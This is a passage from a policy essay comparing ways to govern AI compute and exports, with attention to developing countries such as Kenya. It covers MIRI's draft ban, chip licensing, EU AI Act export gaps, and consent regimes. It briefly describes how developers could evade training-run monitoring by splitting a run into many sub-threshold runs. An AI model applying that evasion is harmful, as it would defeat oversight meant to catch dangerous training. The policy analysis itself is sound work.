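*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a set amount of computation. The proposal would keep chip sales legal but require approval for each sale and give each buyer a quota. A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the limits and sort buyers into classes. The choice of host matters a great deal to Kenya, which has a vote in the UN General Assembly but belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The proposal is a framework rather than a treaty text, and it does not specify how much computing power a poor country would get.

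Under an unusual proposal called "offline licensing", each chip could perform a limited number of operations before it slowed down or stopped, unless a regulator renewed its licence. The regulator could refuse if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. This would let the regulator keep control after delivery, but a hospital in Ghana that now owns its chips outright would depend on a foreign authority to keep them running.

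Most of the necessary technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips. Export controls, physical inspections and rough monitoring of electricity use are available today. Reliable off-switches and meters inside the chips still need research. The paper cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A simpler version in the chip's built-in software could come sooner, but skilled users might break it.

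*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, possibly for decades.

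Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. A university with a small cluster could do some training without permission, but it could not secretly train a large model from scratch. The limit of 16 H100s is less than a hundredth of the 1,700 a year that the 2025 American rule let each buyer import without a licence. A ministry that wanted to run Kimi K3 on its own machines would exceed the limit and have to accept inspectors.

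Non-proliferation could also work without a membership list. Suppliers could aim controls at terrorists and rogue states by requiring a licence for each chip sale, with exemptions for companies that have good records and report every resale. Governments could agree to forbid publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills, but let vetted scientists use it online. A Kenyan laboratory would probably prefer this to a ban on its whole country, but it would have no guaranteed supply, and its access would depend on which states the supplying government considered rogue.

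| Proposal | Main restriction | Who may join | What outsiders lose | What poorer members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | No large exports of leading chips to countries that fail the checks | Any country that passes, though probably US allies first | Leading chips | Chips, training and joint projects, in no fixed amount |
| Compute Pause Button | Approval and quotas for chip sales, and a cap on training | Not specified | Chips that regulators refuse to approve | Possible help with inspections |
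| MIRI draft | Caps on training and on unmonitored chips | All countries, led by the United States and China | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with possible sanctions | Security, and access to computing for permitted uses |
| Controls on rogue actors | Licences for chips, and no release of the most dangerous weights | No membership | Chips and dangerous models, for the targets | Vetted online access |

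The MIRI draft would begin with a council of the United States and China, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that these two countries lead in AI and that a small council can make changes quickly. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest starting with transparency measures. A poor country would have good reason to ask for its guaranteed computing access at that stage, before it gave up anything.

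### Whether the EU lets companies export what it bans at home

None of these proposals covers AI products that harm people in the country that buys them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several such products and uses within the EU. It bars employers, for example, from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Act does not generally stop European companies from selling banned systems to customers elsewhere.

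According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the EU's AI Act covers systems that companies place on the market or put into service in the EU, and systems whose output people use there. If a Dutch company sells emotion-tracking software to a call centre in Nairobi and only Kenyan managers see the results, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not apply. The ban probably does apply if the call centre sends its workers' scores to a client in Germany.

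The Act can therefore place duties on an African company more easily than it can stop a European exporter. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the example of a company in Lagos or Nairobi that produces a credit score a European lender relies on. The company may have to consider the Act even though it runs the system at home. The Act protects the European borrower in this case, but it gives no protection to a worker in Kenya who is subject to a Dutch system.

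*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that the draft would let European vendors sell oppressive governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. It noted that the French company Idemia, then called Morpho, had already sold facial recognition to Shanghai's police, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security.

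In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed applying the AI Act to EU-based providers that sold prohibited systems outside the EU. The final text left this out. Amnesty International called the result a double standard, because European companies could still profit abroad from technology that the EU considered too harmful for its own residents.

Industry groups had made the opposite case a few years earlier, when the EU was revising its export law for dual-use goods. They argued that controls that applied only in Europe would shift sales to foreign competitors. The revised law, in force since 2021, can require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations. However, this rule covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it probably would not apply to a system that a call centre uses openly to watch its workers'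 faces.

The industry's argument that competitors would make the sale instead is plausible for facial recognition, which Chinese companies also sell. Lawmakers can still reasonably consider the harm their own country's exports do, as France's Constitutional Council accepted for banned pesticides. But an export ban protects people in a city such as Nairobi only if the buyer abandons the purchase or gets a less harmful system.

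A simple export ban would also block some harmless sales. The EU forbids emotion recognition at work but allows it in much medical research, and the software may be identical. Customs officers cannot tell from the product how it will be used, so the exporter would have to find out what the buyer plans to do with it.

### What prior consent would require for an AI system

A consent procedure is a possible compromise between free sale and a ban. Suppose a French company wants to sell live facial recognition to the police in Nairobi. In the EU, police may use such a system in public places only in narrow cases, such as searching for a missing person. If AI exports were treated the way the Rotterdam Convention treats chemicals, that restriction would require the company to notify the French authorities before its first sale to Kenya. The authorities would then notify Kenya.

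The notice would have to name the buyer, the purpose, the place where the supplier processes the images and anyone who can change the system remotely. It would also need hazard information, which is harder to write for AI than for a pesticide. An official can learn very little from a claim of 99.9% accuracy. If cameras scan 100,000 people a day and wrongly match 0.1% of them, they flag 100 innocent people. If ten wanted people also walk past and the system spots nine, only 9 of its 109 matches, about 8%, are correct. The supplier should report the rates of false and missed matches from tests on people similar to those in Nairobi, along with the reasons for the EU's restriction.

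The hardest part is choosing the importing authority. Under the waste and chemical treaties, a ministry usually decides whether a private company may import something. Here the buyer is the police, so an interior ministry would approve its own purchase. Kenya's data protection commissioner would be a better choice, with the power to refuse and a duty to publish the reasons. But this safeguard protects nobody if the government can ignore the commissioner. The exporting state should therefore have to block a sale if it expects serious abuse, much as the Basel Convention requires exporting states to block waste shipments they expect the importer to handle unsafely.

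The procedure also needs a rule for cases where a government does not reply. If the EU bans or tightly restricts a system, its sale should not go ahead without a reply, which is the rule Zambia and India defended for waste. For ordinary AI products, a notice without a waiting period would be enough. For example, users of the medical tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests needed to know which hospitals' records had shaped its advice, but making every clinic wait for government consent would do more harm than good.

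A supplier can quickly update an AI system after an official approves it, whereas a shipment of waste doesn't change much. Approval would therefore have to cover a stated purpose, and the supplier would need new approval before adding a function such as emotion recognition. An approval could expire after 12 months, as a general approval for repeated waste shipments does.

This would work reasonably well for a hosted service, since the supplier can switch off a customer that breaks the conditions. It would hardly work for open weights, because a person in Nairobi can download a model without the developer knowing that an import has taken place. At most, the developer could send all countries a hazard notice before publication, and no country could refuse on its own.

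### Where the comparisons with earlier controls fail

| Item | Can officials detect it? | Can buyers copy it? | Can the supplier recall it? | Other suppliers | Where most harm falls | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | In large data centres, less easily at borders | Only with an advanced factory | Hardly, with today's chips | Few outside US control | Often other countries | Very large |
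| Published weights | Hardly | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Several, mostly Chinese | Anywhere | Very large |
| Model services | Yes, through the supplier's logs | Only the answers | Future use only | Few at the frontier, many below it | Anywhere | Very large |
| Hazardous waste | With tests at the port | Nobody needs to | Sometimes, by return shipment | Many | Near the importing plant | Moderate, mostly recycling |
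| Pesticides and industrial chemicals | With labels and laboratory tests | With a chemical factory | Unused stock only | Many for older products | Farms and workplaces in the importing country | Large |
| Nuclear material | Yes, by its radiation | No, and producing it is hard | Sometimes | Few | Often other countries | Moderate, mostly power and medicine |
| Armed drones | Yes | With an aircraft industry | No, but spare parts can stop | Several | War zones | Small and mostly military |

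Treaty drafters favor the comparison with nuclear controls because uranium enrichment and AI training both need large, expensive facilities. Chips should be even easier to control in one respect, because their supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

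The comparison with nuclear controls fails first at the border because, as Ansari points out, detectors can find radioactive material, while a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Developers could also avoid monitoring by splitting up a model's training. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

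Enriched uranium stays usable for a long time, while a chip soon falls behind newer ones, which is why Belfield thinks a cut-off would hurt quickly. That is true for a country trying to keep up with the frontier, but for someone who only wants to reach a fixed level of dangerous ability, old chips become more useful as training methods improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need only about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. They use this trend to justify restricting research as well as chips.

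The biggest difference for developing countries is that AI chips have much more lawful use than nuclear technology. Few people outside the energy and medical industries would notice if a country had no enriched uranium, whereas hospitals, farms and software companies can all use the same AI chips. Refusing nine harmless buyers to stop one dangerous one may therefore be tolerable for centrifuges but very harmful for AI.

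The comparison with waste exports fails because the harm from AI can spread beyond the importing country. A hacker in one country can use a model against a bank in another, so the first country's consent to the import does not protect the second. An exporter also cannot take back a model file the way Canada eventually took back its containers of waste from the Philippines.

Chemicals are a better comparison for AI products with known faults, but a chemical is the same substance in every country, while an AI system may work well in English and badly in Twi. The system's risks also depend on the user's instructions. Officials also cannot easily sort general models by their ordinary uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals, because the same model can write payroll software and code to attack it. They can sort functions or users instead, which is closer to what Anthropic and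 OpenAI do in their cyber programmes.

Armed drones show how quickly a new exporter can take over a market. But they are much easier to identify than dangerous AI, and refusing to export them does not deprive schools of a useful tool, as refusing to export AI can. A drone supplier that withholds spare parts reduces the buyer's fleet only slowly, while the supplier of an online model can cut off a user at once. Rules that rely on cutting off access do not work for downloadable copies of the same model.

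### Total prohibition

The case for a total ban is strongest when a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments should halt development before anyone trains the dangerous model. A ban is also fairly easy to verify, because an inspector who finds 200 H100s in an undeclared building doesn't need to work out what the owner intended.

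The MIRI draft might keep poorer states inside the system because it would also stop the United States and China from training larger models, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Malawi, for example, would not have trained a frontier model anyway, and people there could keep using existing ones.

A ban on training mostly limits countries that could train a frontier model, while a ban on chip exports mostly limits those that could not. The MIRI draft combines the two. Its research limits would hurt poor countries too, since cheaper training methods matter most to people with few chips. A long halt would also delay better medical tools and models for neglected languages. These harms are clearly justified if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but far too great if the main danger is ordinary hacking.

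A narrower ban on publishing the weights of models that give expert help with making a pandemic virus is easier to support, because clinics and farms would lose almost nothing and one release could do enormous harm. The main suppliers would all have to agree to it, since a single published copy would make the ban ineffective.

### Tight licensing

Licensing lets officials distinguish between buyers, so they can approve a university's order and refuse a front company's. They can also tighten or relax the conditions as the technology changes. Ansari's assessment also supports licensing on practical grounds, because export controls already exist, while most hardware for verifying a treaty does not. He cites an economic model in which very strict controls push a rival to build its own industry faster, while very loose ones let evasion continue. Licensing allows officials to aim for a level of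 control between the two.

An export regime can keep countries in if it usually approves honest applicants. A country that expects approval has a reason to track its chips and cooperate with inspectors. Belfield's proposed agreement would strengthen that reason by letting countries that failed the checks return once they passed. The American rules do less to encourage cooperation, since BIS put Singapore on its list of diversion risks despite Singapore's enforcement.

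The effect of licensing on development depends more on the detailed rules than on the principle. Unless the rules exempt small orders, set deadlines for decisions and require written reasons, delays can amount to a ban for anyone who cannot afford lawyers. Licensing also does little to control model weights that are already public.

### Managed access with guaranteed minimum terms

Managed access allows the widest use of a powerful model while still letting the supplier cut off a particular user. Minimum terms would limit the power of the supplier, or its government, to cut off other users. These terms could guarantee published criteria, appeals and notice before withdrawal. They could also give essential services a right to keep using an older model if they lost access to the newest one.

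After the June 2026 shutdown, governments as well as companies would have to sign these terms. Governments would still need an emergency power, so a sensible agreement would let them immediately suspend a dangerous function, such as writing attack code. It would also require them to give reasons within a fixed time and keep unrelated uses, such as school timetabling, running.

A promise from Washington may not be enough for countries that remember the shutdown. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as one model for an AI access scheme. The bank holds low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a country can buy reactor fuel from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons and the country has followed the inspection rules.

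An AI version could keep computers and a capable open-weight model ready in several countries. Forty H100s are enough to load Kimi K3. At the 2025 price, 800 chips, enough for 20 countries, would cost about $25 million, a small part of the €500 million fund proposed in France. That excludes buildings, electricity and staff. The cost would still be modest for keeping a few hospitals and emergency teams running, but serving millions of people would take far more hardware.

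Managed access protects against severe misuse less well than a ban does, because vetting and monitoring both miss some attackers. It also cannot control people who use open models instead, although better access would give honest users less reason to switch. For most current uses these risks seem acceptable, and the gain for development is much greater than under either alternative. But if a model could help one person kill millions, missing even a few attackers would be unacceptable.
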